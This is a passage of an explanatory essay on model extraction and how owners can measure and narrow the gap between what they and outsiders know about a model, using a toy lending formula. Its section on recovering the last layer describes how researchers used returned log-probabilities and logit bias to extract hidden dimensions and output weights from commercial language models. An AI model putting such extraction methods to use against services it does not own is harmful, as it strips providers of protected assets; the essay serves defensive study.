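An outsider can avoid most of these queries by studying a different model. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) describes a method that queries the closed model once, then uses a smaller open model to calculate how much each part of the prompt contributes to the probability of the closed model's answer. The open model supplies exact probabilities with little computation, but they are its own, and it may depend on different words than the closed model does. Rauba and colleagues found low correlations between the models they compared, which is a reason to distrust this shortcut until someone has checked it on the closed model.

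Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, instead train a surrogate on the target's own answers. The surrogate learns to score pairs of prompt and answer rather than write text, giving a low number, called an energy, to genuine pairs and a higher one to mismatched pairs. A second network then learns which sentences of the prompt keep the energy low for a chosen sentence of the answer. The system has 181 million parameters, compared with billions in most language models, and after training it explains new answers without querying the target again.

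One of their experiments, on answers from GPT-4o mini, shows that a surrogate can learn to recognise a model's style while learning almost nothing about what the model's answers are based on. The first version of the surrogate learned only to distinguish the model's answers from those of people and other models. The researchers then gave it a sentence from an answer and two sentences that might have led to it, one that supported it and one that was only on the same topic. The surrogate picked the supporting sentence 57.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A version that also trained on mismatched fragments of prompts and answers scored 95.4%.

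Even the 95.4% is weak evidence of what influenced GPT-4o mini. Another language model wrote the 500 test cases, and the sentence counted as correct was the one that logically supported the answer, whether or not deleting it would have changed GPT-4o mini's answer. In another test, five language models rated how important each sentence of a prompt was. The system's top choice was among their highest-rated sentences in 64% to 75% of cases. This makes its explanations plausible, but an outsider still has to delete a sentence and query the target again to find out whether it mattered.

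### Recovering the last layer

None of these methods reveals the model's parameters, and the older extraction attacks don't work on large language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) explains that those attacks mostly rely on small numerical changes to the input and on networks made of simple ReLU units. But language models take tokens as input, contain other kinds of components, and are orders of magnitude larger. The paper's attack therefore starts at the output end and recovers only the last layer.

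A language model condenses the prompt into a list of h internal numbers, then multiplies that list by a matrix W to get one score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

scores = W · g(prompt)

Here g(prompt) is the internal list, and h is much smaller than l. In the open model LLaMA 7B, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000.

A toy model might have two internal numbers, a and b, and give three tokens the scores a, b and a + b. If two prompts produce the scores (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the scores for every later prompt are a combination of those two. For example, (2, 3, 5) is twice the first plus three times the second. However many prompts the outsider sends, he finds only two independent directions, so he can infer that the model has two internal numbers (h = 2).

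On a real model, he collects slightly more than h lists of scores and counts the independent directions with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that copes with rounding errors. For an open model with 2,048 internal numbers, the count stopped rising at 2,048. For five of the six open models tested, the estimate was exact or off by one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the attack found 757, although the specification lists 768. Carlini and colleagues showed that the attack was right in a sense, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. As with the lender's documentation, queries revealed something the official description left out.

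The same calculation recovers W, though not uniquely. Doubling all the internal numbers and halving W would leave every score unchanged, as would many other ways of mixing the internal numbers and adjusting W to compensate. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a refinement by Carlini and colleagues that can reduce this ambiguity. The model's final normalisation step places the internal lists on a sphere, so the scores lie on an ellipsoid, and fitting the ellipsoid's shape determines W up to rotations and reflections. According to the same paper, the count of directions can overstate how much independent information the internal list carries, just as a wire bent through three dimensions is still one-dimensional.

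Commercial services didn't return all the scores, but some returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By combining many such requests, the researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores for a prompt. They extracted the whole matrix from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. For gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered only h, for under $200, and estimated that the matrix would cost less than $2,000. After they disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive.

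The developer already knew these numbers, and OpenAI helped confirm the results. A lender renting the model might not have known them, but knowing them would hardly help it predict a recommendation. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer holds about 131 million (2%) of the roughly 7 billion parameters, and the rest of the model determines which internal list a letter produces.

### Reasoning text and copied abilities

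A reasoning model's intermediate text looks like an unusually detailed explanation of its answer. Some developers release this text in full, while others release a summary or hide it. Rezaee and colleagues object to relying on explanations that a model writes on request, because these come from the same process the outsider wants to check and may be plausible but false. Reasoning text differs in that the model writes it before the answer, so the answer may depend on it, though the text can still leave out something that affected the answer.

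An outsider can test for such omissions. Suppose the reasoning discusses the applicant's income but never mentions her name. The outsider replaces the name with another and collects 40 answers to each version. If the approval rate falls from 80% to 50%, the reasoning left out a factor that affected the decisions. The test takes 80 queries and reveals the effect of the name even when the service hides the reasoning. Naudot and colleagues suggest treating the steps of the reasoning as inputs and measuring what each contributes. Their method requires the actual steps, not a summary, and some way to rerun the model without one of them.

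Full reasoning text may be more valuable to someone who wants to distill the model, which means training another model on its answers to copy its abilities. Each query then yields the steps of a solution as well as the result. If the developer releases only a summary, copiers have less to train on but still get the final answers. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which a copy came close to GPT-3.5's performance with minimal resources.

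That result concerns abilities, and models with similar abilities can behave differently. Two models that each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly may disagree on as many as 20% of them. A copier who only wants a capable model can ignore those differences, but they matter to an outsider who wants to predict the lender's recommendations. Letters near the boundary have no agreed correct answer, so the two models may treat them differently.

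Fidelity, the usual measure of a copy, can also mislead when answers are random. For the letter that the model approves 80% of the time, a perfect copy with the same probabilities would agree with it only 68% of the time. A crude copy that always approved would agree 80% of the time and so appear better. The outsider should instead compare how often each model approves the same letter, which takes many answers from each.

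## How can an organisation measure the gap?

There appears to be no accepted measure of the knowledge gap. In 2026 Oksuz and colleagues still listed the lack of a standard measure of what explanations leak as an open problem, and such a measure would cover only the outsider's half of the gap. But researchers have published methods for most parts of the measurement. An organisation can ask one team to learn the model as an outsider would, ask the model's own team what it believes the model does, and check both teams' answers against the model's actual behaviour. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, so the procedure below is not an established method.

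### The outsider's side

The first piece comes from Hall's O'Reilly essay, which advised owners to attack their own models as a white-hat exercise, by training surrogates on the models' predictions. Hall wanted owners to record how accurate different types of surrogate become and what the surrogates reveal, such as trends, customer segments, and rules for impersonating someone who would get a favourable decision.

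H2O.ai sells software that automates part of this exercise. According to its manual page *Model inversion attack*, the software trains a surrogate and reports how likely a surrogate is to resemble the original. It doesn't test what the owner's staff know, so it can't measure the gap by itself.

Anyone who plays the outsider should have only public access and should never have worked on the model. Seven queries were enough to recover the lender's formula, but only for an outsider who guessed that it contained products of pairs. A colleague who had read the code would make that guess immediately.

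Real outsiders may or may not know what type of model they face, so the team should test both cases. Khouna and colleagues did this when they tested older attacks on trees and forests. They trained one surrogate of the target's type with the target's settings, one of the same type with default settings, and a neural network. Knowing the type raised fidelity. Knowing the settings as well made little difference and sometimes slowed the surrogate's learning.

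Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting fidelity as a curve against the number of queries, because a single final figure may not show whether explanations saved ten queries or millions. Khouna and colleagues, for instance, recorded fidelity every 20 queries. The owner can then read off the fidelity at the number of queries its service allows. A lender that offers 50 free quotes a day, for example, allows an outsider up to 18,250 queries a year. If the service releases explanations, the team should draw a second curve that uses them and keep everything else the same. The distance between the curves then shows how much the explanations add to the leakage.

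These curves can stay flat and then jump. In the seven-query recovery of the lender's formula, fidelity reaches 87.5% after two queries, doesn't change over the next four, and rises to 100% with the seventh. A team that stopped after six queries would report that an outsider can learn no more than the documentation contains.

### Which inputs to test on

Khouna and colleagues measured fidelity on real cases held back from training and on 3,000 inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space. The first test measures how well a surrogate predicts decisions about the people the model serves, and the second checks whether it also matches the model on inputs that are rare among real people but that an attacker can still send.

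In their experiments, the two figures nearly agreed. For random forests trained on the COMPAS data, surrogates built from 3,000 requests scored 99% to 100% on the evenly spread inputs and 98% to 100% on the real cases. But that dataset has only five input variables, three of them yes-or-no, so 3,000 requests may cover much of the input space.

The choice of inputs can reverse the result. Suppose again that x2 and x3 are always equal among the lender's real applicants, and that an outsider has built the copy x1 + x2². The lender's staff still believe that only x1 matters.

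| Account of the model | Right on real applicants | Right across the whole input space |
|---|---|---|
| Owner: x1 | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Outsider: x1 + x2² | 100% | 81.3% |

The outsider leads by 16.7 points on real applicants, and the owner leads by 6.2 points across the whole space. The first column is the relevant one if the concern is that a journalist could describe how the lender treats the public. The second matters more if the concern is that an attacker could submit odd combinations of inputs, unless the service rejects them.

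Neither column would show that a surrogate had missed a rule affecting one applicant in 10,000, because the miss would barely change its average score. The owner can read the model's splits, so it can check for such misses by drawing the same number of test inputs from every leaf, however few applicants land there, and reporting the worst leaf's score along with the average.

### What the owner's team believes

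For the owner's half, the closest tested method is measuring simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output on new inputs. Researchers developed it to judge explanations. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) described it as the most widely used way to test with people whether explanations help them understand a model, rather than whether they like the explanations.

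Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a careful version with 32 trained undergraduates. In one test, each student studied 16 cases with the model's answers, then predicted its answers on new cases. The student then saw the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted again. In a second test, students saw an input and the model's answer, then predicted how the model would answer an edited version of the input. The second test is closer to what an owner needs because it measures whether people can predict the effect of a change.

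Half of the test cases were ones the model had got wrong. Without this balance, people can score well by knowing the subject and nothing about the model. Suppose a lender's model predicts defaults correctly for 90% of borrowers. An employee who knew exactly who would default would match 90% of its predictions without knowing how it works. On a balanced set, the same employee would match only 50%.

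Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted 62.7% of the answers from a model that classified film reviews and 70.7% from a model that predicted income from census records. LIME, one of the explanation methods, raised their accuracy on the income model by 11.3 points, give or take 8.8. When Hase and Bansal combined the two tests, no other method clearly helped with either model. The students' ratings of an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them with edited inputs. This is a good reason to test how well a team can predict its model's answers instead of asking its members how well they understand the model.

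The students had not built the models, so the experiment validates the form of the test but gives no idea how owners would do. An owner would also have to change the material. The model team should work from its documentation and experience, not from 16 examples, and it should write down its predictions before anyone shows it the other team's results. Those predictions should cover three things:

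- The decision on each of a set of new and edited inputs.
- Whether raising each input raises the score, lowers it, does nothing, or depends on other inputs.
- Which inputs interact.

The owner can check the directions by querying the model with altered copies of many applicants' records, as Bilodeau and colleagues did. The owner can check the interactions by repeating the four-query test from several baselines.

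An organisation could usefully run the test twice, once with the people who know the model best and once with a newcomer who has only the documentation. Hall valued documentation because it preserves knowledge as teams change. If the experienced staff predict 95% of decisions correctly and the newcomer predicts 80%, the organisation's accuracy could fall by 15 percentage points if a few employees left.

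Using a language model in place of the newcomer would be cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution. The study asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers. On several datasets, they were right more than 70% of the time when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no information about the classifier. The study used equal numbers of cases that the classifier got right and wrong, so always giving the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, a language model must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

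Balancing is not enough, because two systems can find the same cases hard, and the same could be true of people. The owner should include a comparison group that knows about lending but has never seen this model, and count only the points by which the model team beats that group. Including more of the model's errors, as Poché and colleagues recommend, would also help.

Staff who score well on such a test may still fail to notice when the model goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 participants. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs predicted its output better, but seeing a model's workings made people worse at detecting its sizeable mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload.

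### The gap for the lender

The owner's account of the lender's model, that only x1 matters, is right on 87.5% of decisions, and the outsider's recovered formula is right on all of them. The outsider needs several queries to reach this gap of 12.5 percentage points in his favour. The table assumes that he treats any coefficient he has not yet measured as zero. A minus sign means that the owner's account is more accurate.

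| Queries | Outsider's fidelity, scores only | Gap | Outsider's fidelity, scores and gradients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −37.5 | 87.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 0 | 100% | 12.5 |
| 6 | 87.5% | 0 | 100% | 12.5 |
| 7 | 100% | 12.5 | 100% | 12.5 |

The most informative measure may be the number of queries an outsider needs to know the model better than its owner does. In this example, the outsider needs seven if the service returns scores and two if it also returns gradients. For a real model the number might be in the thousands, and the owner could compare it with the service's rate limits.

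A larger test set also gives a more precise estimate of the gap. If the true gap is 12.5 points, the margin of error is about 6.5 points either way with 100 test applicants and about 2 points with 1,000. A computer can easily apply a written rule such as "approve if x1 is above 0" to 1,000 cases, but staff who rely on judgement may tire long before that. Most of the gap comes from applicants whose x1 is between −0.5 and 0.5, which the average doesn't show.

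Counting the behaviours that each side describes correctly gives a different result:

| Behaviour of the lender's model | Owner | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Raising x1 raises the score | Right | Right |
| The effect of x1 doesn't depend on other inputs | Right | Right |
| The direction of x2's effect depends on x3 | Wrong | Right |
| The direction of x3's effect depends on x2 | Wrong | Right |
| x2 and x3 interact | Wrong | Right |

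The owner is right about two of the five behaviours and the outsider about all five, a gap of 60 points. The two measures can also give opposite results. Suppose another outsider trains a large neural network on the lender's answers and reaches 99% fidelity, but can't describe anything the model does. He is 11.5 points ahead of the owner on decisions and 40 points behind on behaviours.

The second measure is easier to manipulate because someone has to write the list. The last three rows all follow from the product of x2 and x3. If the list treated them as one behaviour, the owner would be right about two out of three behaviours, and the gap would shrink to 33 points. Someone who has full access to the model and belongs to neither team should therefore finalise the list before the test. Even that person can list only behaviours that someone has found. If both teams and the author of the list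 have overlooked a rule, the measured gap for that rule will be zero, however much damage it could do.

### Estimating what real users have learned

A white-hat exercise estimates what an outsider could learn. In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) tried to estimate what each user of a cloud service could already have learned. Their tool monitors a deployed decision tree and calculates an "extraction status" for each user from their queries and the tree's answers.

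The first version of the monitor trains its own decision tree on those queries and answers. It then measures how well that tree sorts a validation set, a sample of cases from the owner with known classes. The disorder of a set S is its entropy,

Entropy(S) = −Σ pi·log pi

where pi is the share of cases in class i. A tree T divides S among its leaves, and its information gain is the amount by which this reduces the disorder:

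Gain(T) = Entropy(S) − Σ (|Sl| / |S|)·Entropy(Sl)

Here Sl is the set of cases that reach leaf l. The extraction status is the gain of the user's tree as a percentage of the gain of the owner's tree.

For the lender, suppose the owner's large tree reproduces the model's decisions almost exactly, and the validation set is labelled with those decisions. Half the applicants are approved, so the entropy is 1 bit, and the owner's tree removes nearly all of it. A user's tree that splits only at x1 = 0 produces two groups, and in each group 12.5% of the decisions differ from the majority. The remaining entropy is 0.54 bits, so the gain is 0.46 bits and the extraction status is 46%. The same tree has a fidelity of 87.5%, so an owner who read the status as a fidelity would badly underestimate how often the user's tree matches the model.

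Storing every query and retraining trees takes a lot of memory and computation, so the second version keeps only a summary. For each user and each leaf of the owner's tree, it records the lowest and highest values the user has tried for each input. These limits form a box, and the monitor compares the volume of the user's boxes with the volume of each class. If a leaf covers x1 and x2 from 0 to 1, and a user has sent (0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.6), the box measures 0.5 by 0.5 and covers a quarter of the leaf. This version works only for numerical inputs.

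Both versions can also combine users who may be working together. Checking every possible group would take too long, so the monitor starts with the user who has learned most and repeatedly adds whichever user contributes most to the total. In one simulation, where ten users attacked the same tree at once, the status after 1,000 queries each was 28% for the most informed user, 51% for the most informed three combined and 69% for the most informed five.

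Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitor only on decision trees, using four datasets. In the first version, the status was initially higher than the accuracy of the copy a simulated attacker had built, because the attack recovered one leaf at a time and didn't use all the information in the answers it received. This error is reasonable for an owner, since a cleverer attacker could have made better use of the same answers.

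The opposite error, underestimating what the outsider has learned, is more serious. The seven queries reveal the lender's whole formula to the outsider, but if the monitor trained a tree on the labels from those queries, it would report a status of about 29%. The outsider finds the formula by using the scores and guessing the form of the model, and the monitor's tree does neither.

### Ranking what outsiders bring with them

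Since outsiders' prior knowledge matters so much, the owner should record what information its white-hat team had. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) offers a way to do this by sorting an attacker's information into four categories, covering the model, the data, the training procedure and any defences. Within a category, one source of information ranks above another if anyone who has the first can efficiently work out the second. For example, scores rank above labels because the highest score gives the label. Knowing a model's exact architecture ranks above having a list of possible architectures.

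Some sources of information, such as labels and knowledge of the architecture, can't be ranked because each gives an outsider something the other doesn't. Fenaux and Kerschbaum deliberately avoid putting numbers on information because they consider it too hard to quantify precisely, so their framework can't measure the gap between two attackers.

Ranking attackers by their access can still help an owner decide which tests to run. If a team with scores could reach only 90% fidelity, it would do no better with labels alone, so the owner might skip the labels-only test. The owner could not skip a test for an attacker who gets labels but also has real loan records, because neither that attacker nor the team with scores ranks above the other.

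Fenaux and Kerschbaum also used the framework to compare published attacks that make image classifiers misclassify images. Some attackers couldn't query the target model but knew its training data and training procedure. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, the best attack of this kind succeeded 93.5% of the time on undefended models, against about 95% to 100% for attackers who could query the model or had its parameters. The comparison is rough because the attacks worked under different limits, but it suggests that an owner should not judge what an outsider can do by query access alone.

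The framework ranks access, not understanding, so it places the lender above every outsider even though the lender is wrong about x2.

### Stronger attackers, shared accounts and new models

The white-hat team's result is a lower limit on what an outsider could achieve. A team that fitted only weighted sums to the lender's scores would get 87.5% at every budget and report a gap of zero. Using several teams or several types of surrogate makes this mistake less likely, but even many failed attempts don't prove that a better attacker would fail.

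The owner also has to read a fidelity curve at the right query budget, because an attacker can spread queries over many identities, as Oksuz and colleagues point out. If five people with 1,000 queries each pool their answers, the owner should look at the curve at 5,000. Kesarwani and colleagues' search for groups doesn't show who is cooperating. It always returns the most informed five users, even if they are strangers, so the 69% is what five users could know if they shared everything.

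Any measurement of the gap can also go out of date. Liang and Li (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, used four years of historical data to trace how the vulnerability of the same commercial platforms to extraction had changed. An owner that retrains its model has to repeat the tests on both the old copy and the old documentation, because each may have become less accurate.

Suppose the lender retrains the model and the score becomes x1 + 0.5·x2·x3. The outsider's old formula and the lender's documentation now each predict 93.75% of decisions. The gap in decisions has fallen from 12.5 points to zero, although neither side has learned anything. The outsider is still right about all five behaviours and the lender about two.

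## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

An owner can narrow the knowledge gap by learning more about its model or by making it harder for outsiders to learn. The lender could find the product of x2 and x3 on its own, or it could stop returning scores so that outsiders are less likely to find it. Only the first option would correct the documentation. The two approaches can also conflict, because a model that the lender's staff can easily read may be easy to copy, and the law often requires lenders to explain their decisions to the people they refuse.

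### Probing, recording and comparing

In an O'Reilly essay, Hall advised owners to use sensitivity analysis on their own models to find the values, and combinations of values, that cause large swings in predictions, and then to screen live applications for those combinations. The lender could run the 5,000-query Sobol analysis on its own computer, with no rate limit and no charge. The total index for x2 would be near 0.25, although the documentation implies 0, and the individual curves would show that the effect of x2 depends on x3.

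This mostly takes staff time. Staff have to repeat the work after retraining, which can change how the model behaves. They also have to interpret the results correctly, which few of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study could do. There seems to be no study of what an owner's staff knew before and after such an exercise, but they should learn at least as much from it as an outsider would, because they have better access to the model.

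What the staff learn has to remain available after they leave. According to Hall, banks have used documentation for this purpose for decades, mostly with transparent linear models. He wanted it to cover security too, including weaknesses the team has found or expects. But documentation also preserves mistakes, as the lender's does. The lender could reduce this risk by recording the queries behind each claim. A newcomer who read that x2 has no effect would then see that the only evidence came from the average applicant, and could test a different one.

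In their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, US bank supervisors called for documentation that would let people unfamiliar with a model understand how it works and what its limits are. They also noted that banks may not see the code of models they buy, and may then have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models.

Hall also suggested running a simple, trusted benchmark model alongside the complex one. When the two disagree strongly, the owner uses the benchmark's prediction or sends the case to a person, and records it as a possible attack. If the lender used its documented rule as the benchmark, the rule and the model would disagree on one applicant in eight, so 1,000 applications a week would mean 125 manual reviews.

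That is expensive, but the disagreements would show a pattern. When the model approves an applicant despite a negative x1, x2 and x3 always have the same sign, and when it refuses an applicant despite a positive x1, they always have opposite signs. A reviewer who sorted a week's cases by x2 and x3 could notice this without knowing about Sobol indices. The lender could then improve the benchmark, which would reduce the number of reviews.

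### Models that people can read

The owner could also replace the complex model with a simpler one. A partial step is to train a monotonic model, which is constrained so that raising a chosen input can never lower the score. Staff then know the direction of that input's effect for every applicant without testing it.

The lender's current formula would break such a constraint on x2, because a higher x2 lowers the score whenever x3 is negative. If that pattern reflects how people repay loans, the constraint would reduce accuracy. If it is an accident of the training data, the constraint would remove a pattern the lender couldn't justify.

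A fully interpretable model goes further, since people can follow the whole route from an application to a decision. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, compared a short list of rules with two kinds of tree ensemble on credit data:

| Data | People | Rules | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 10,459 | 71.3% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
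| German credit | 1,000 | 75.5% | 76.5% | 75.5% |
| Loan approvals | 480 | 84.4% | 80.2% | 83.3% |

The researchers call the accuracy of the rules comparable, which seems fair. They tested each model on a fifth of the data, so the loan approval figures are based on 96 people, and one wrong prediction changes a model's accuracy by about a percentage point. The FICO comparison is more reliable, and there the rules were 1.7 points less accurate than boosted trees. For a lender with 100,000 applicants, that would mean about 1,700 more wrong predictions. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the lender is harmed by not understanding its model.

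Hall thought that interpretable models might be harder to attack, because their mechanisms are visible and there are fewer surprises. Zhong and colleagues worry that they are easier to copy. Both can be true, because a short list of rules leaves less overlooked behaviour for an attacker to exploit but is also easier to reconstruct. Copying becomes easier still if the service explains its decisions, since an accurate explanation from such a model reveals part of the model. Zhong and colleagues fear that companies will therefore keep their black boxes and release explanations that don't reflect how those models work.

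### Faithful explanations that reveal less

One solution, Faithful Defense, applies to models made of rules, each with one or more conditions. The lender refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. Many credit scorecards can be converted to this form.

Suppose one rule in a lender's model refuses everyone with an income below $20,000, and 200 of 1,000 past applicants meet that condition. A refused applicant earns $15,000, is 23 years old and has no savings account. If the lender's explanation is "income below $20,000", an attacker learns how the model treats all 200. Faithful Defense adds other conditions that are true of this applicant. Of the 200, 40 are under 25 and 90 have no savings account, so it adds "under 25" to cover fewer people. The lender then tells the applicant that it refuses people under 25 who earn less than $20,000, which is true for all 40 but doesn't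 reveal how the model treats the other 160.

In general, let R be the conditions of the rule that the applicant meets and A the added conditions. The method solves

minimise N(R ∪ A), with at most l conditions in A

where N counts the past applicants who meet every condition listed. This amounts to choosing the conditions that exclude the most people, a known NP-hard problem. The quick version repeatedly adds whichever condition excludes the most of those who remain. It is certain to exclude at least 63% as many people as the best choice would, and it usually took less than 0.1 seconds. If a later applicant fits an explanation the service has already given, the service repeats it and so reveals nothing new.

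Zhong and colleagues tested the method with three added conditions against attackers who could make 2,000 queries and knew the distribution of each input separately. The attackers built copies that rejected anyone who fitted an explanation the attackers had seen, and used a decision tree for everyone else. On the FICO and German data, the method usually caused the copies to make more mistakes than they did when the service returned the bare rule or added conditions at random. Sometimes the attackers learned almost no more than they would have without explanations. The benefit was less clear on the loan approvals, the smallest dataset.

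In some tests, LIME explanations protected the model as well as Faithful Defense or slightly better after 1,000 queries, but they were often false. On the FICO data, 19.8% of the people the model would approve fitted a LIME explanation of why someone else was refused. With Faithful Defense, the figure was always zero.

The explanation is "faithful" only in a narrow sense. The applicant might conclude that she only has to wait until she is 25, but age isn't part of the lender's rule, so the lender would still refuse her. Zhong and colleagues answer that the lender could split its rule into one for people under 25 and one for everyone else without changing any decision, and the explanation would then match one of the model's rules exactly. That is logically correct but doesn't help her. They accept that the method gives no advice on what to change, because such advice would reveal which inputs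 the model uses.

An attacker can partly undo the protection by resubmitting the application with an age of 30. A second refusal suggests that age was padding. One of the attacks in the experiments varied inputs in roughly this way, so the results already reflect some of this effect. The honest applicant can't run the test because she gets only one decision on one real application, so the method hides more from her than from the attacker it was designed to stop.

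### Limits on access and answers

Owners can slow outsiders by requiring stronger authentication and limiting how many queries each account can make. Hall recommended both, and also suggested delaying the answers. The effect depends on which method the outsider chooses. With a limit of 50 queries a day and a model with 30 inputs:

| Outsider's task | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Find one counterfactual from labels | About 300 | 6 days |
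| Copy a model made of single inputs and products of pairs | 466 | 10 days |
| Explain one decision with LIME | 5,000 | 100 days |
| Run a Sobol analysis, N = 1,000 | 32,000 | 21 months |
| Explain one decision with permutation SHAP | 62,000 | 3.4 years |

The limit stops an outsider who runs popular software at its default settings, but it barely delays one who has guessed the form of the model. Ten accounts would cut each time to a tenth, so the limit does little unless accounts are hard to obtain. A lender can make them hard to obtain by checking identity documents, but it will lose some customers who only wanted a quote.

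The owner can also return less detail with each answer. When two-class logistic regressions returned labels instead of scores, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 20 times as many queries to copy them. Withholding detail seems to help less with larger neural networks. In *PRADA* (2018), which tested classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs, withholding the probabilities lowered the copies' agreement with the originals by at most 3 percentage points, whereas giving the attacker ten times as many real pictures to start from raised agreement by 23 points for digits and 29 for signs.

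Restricting a model's output to labels can make particular attacks less reliable even when it fails to protect the model's overall behaviour. When the researchers altered pictures of digits until a copy misclassified them, the original also misclassified 65% of those pictures if the copy had learned from probabilities, and 48% if it had learned from labels.

Rounding the scores is a weaker version of the same measure. If the lender rounded to one decimal place, the seven-query recovery would still be exact, because all seven scores are whole numbers. If the coefficients had more than one decimal place, the outsider's estimate of each single-input coefficient could be off by up to 0.1, though he could reduce the error with more queries. Honest applicants lose little information through rounding, since a score of −0.1 still looks very different from −1.5. If the lender returns only labels,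 applicants can't tell whether they narrowly missed a loan or had no chance.

Some services could refuse to answer implausible queries. Hall proposed doing this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce ordinary inputs and reproduces unusual ones poorly. Quiring and colleagues added a similar filter to a watermark detector, so that it gave random answers for pictures too unlike normal variations of the original. With a suitable threshold, an attack that had beaten several other defences could no longer remove the watermark. A looser threshold let the attack succeed, and a tighter one risked rejecting legitimate pictures.

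Such a filter would block many of the unrealistic probes that LIME and SHAP rely on. It would do little for the lender in the example, because the lender's inputs are independent and so every combination of values is plausible. Where the filter does work, it also blocks people with unusual circumstances.

### Withheld and noisy explanations

When a service stops releasing explanations, outsiders can still compute most of them from its predictions, which it must keep releasing to be useful. This takes more queries, but only seven instead of two for the lender's formula. In the *Cutpurse* experiments, attackers who received no explanations did about as well on average once they used their own sample of data. Outsiders can't replace a proof that a region contains no exceptions, so withholding one makes more sense.

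Owners can instead add noise to explanations before releasing them. Oksuz and colleagues report one test of this defence against an attack by Yan and colleagues, which trains a surrogate to match both the predictions and the explanations of an image classifier. The noise changed the attack's accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on photographs of house numbers and 0.65 points on CIFAR-10. It apparently left enough of the explanations' structure for the attack to use, and the surrogate could still learn from the unaltered predictions.

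Noise can work much better against a different attack. In another study that Oksuz and colleagues cite, clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations reduced leakage about who was in the training data by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. The owner has to know which part of the explanation an attack depends on. An outsider can also average out random noise by repeating a query. If the lender added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each slope, the average of 100 answers about the same applicant would be off by only about 0.05. The lender could prevent this by always returning the same noise for the same applicant, but the outsider could then average over applicants who differ slightly.

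Differential privacy is a more formal way of adding noise. It limits how much any one training record can change the probability of any output, so an observer can learn little about whether a particular person was in the data. Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, applied it to counterfactuals. They trained a network to generate counterfactuals and added noise during that training. An attacker with no knowledge of the data then sent up to 1,000 random queries and trained a surrogate on the answers. On housing data, the surrogate's agreement with the original was as follows:

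| Noise in the counterfactual generator | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 72% |

The researchers split the houses into two classes at the median price, so guessing would give about 50%. With the strongest noise, the attack was no better than guessing at its lowest point, but agreement rose as the attacker made more queries and ended only 8 points lower than without noise.

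The noise harmed users much more than it hindered a patient attacker. Counterfactuals raised the model's confidence in the desired class by an average of 0.488 without noise but only 0.055 with the strongest noise, so following the explanation would seldom change the outcome. The noisy counterfactuals also resembled real cases less. With that much noise, the attacker could still build a copy almost as good as before.

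This weak protection is less surprising because differential privacy protects individual training records, whereas a copier wants the model's general behaviour, which doesn't depend on any single record. Oksuz and colleagues make this point about models trained with differential privacy, which an outsider can still extract. Training the main model this way also makes it perform worse. On recordings of brain activity, Ezzeddine and colleagues found that the strongest noise reduced accuracy from 94% to 85%, and the share of positive cases that the model correctly identified from 90% to 66%.

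Some of the evidence is positive. In the experiments in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), Oksuz and colleagues found that private counterfactuals brought the attacker's results down towards those he could get from predictions alone. The privacy noise can't lower them further than that, because the attacker still has the predictions.

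### Watching the queries

An owner can look for signs of probing instead of giving everyone worse answers. Watermark researchers developed such detectors first. Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues describe two kinds in *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*. One counts queries close to the decision boundary, because most attacks need many of them. The other looks for queries along a straight line, as in a bisection. The second is more powerful but catches only attacks that search this way. After an alarm, the owner can block the account or switch to a more complicated detector.

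The signal can be strong. When the outsider used bisection on the lender's model to find the flip at x1 = −0.72, five of his ten queries had scores within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with only 5% of ordinary applicants. The lender can look up these scores in its own records, while the outsider sees only labels.

The outsider can hide by mixing in ordinary queries. If he adds 90 to every ten, the share near the boundary falls to 9.5%, but he has to send ten times as many queries. About 285 of every 3,000 would still fall near the boundary, far more than chance would produce if all the queries were ordinary, when about 150 would be expected. Tondi and colleagues designed their detector for such mixtures, and it reliably found attacks that hid only a few useful queries among misleading ones.

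Spreading the queries over accounts helps the attacker more. With 30 accounts of 100 queries each, an account would have nine or ten queries near the boundary. If the lender investigated every account with at least ten, it would catch about half of the attacker's accounts, but it would also flag about 280 of every 10,000 honest accounts that made 100 queries. Some of those would belong to borderline customers who keep trying small changes to get a loan.

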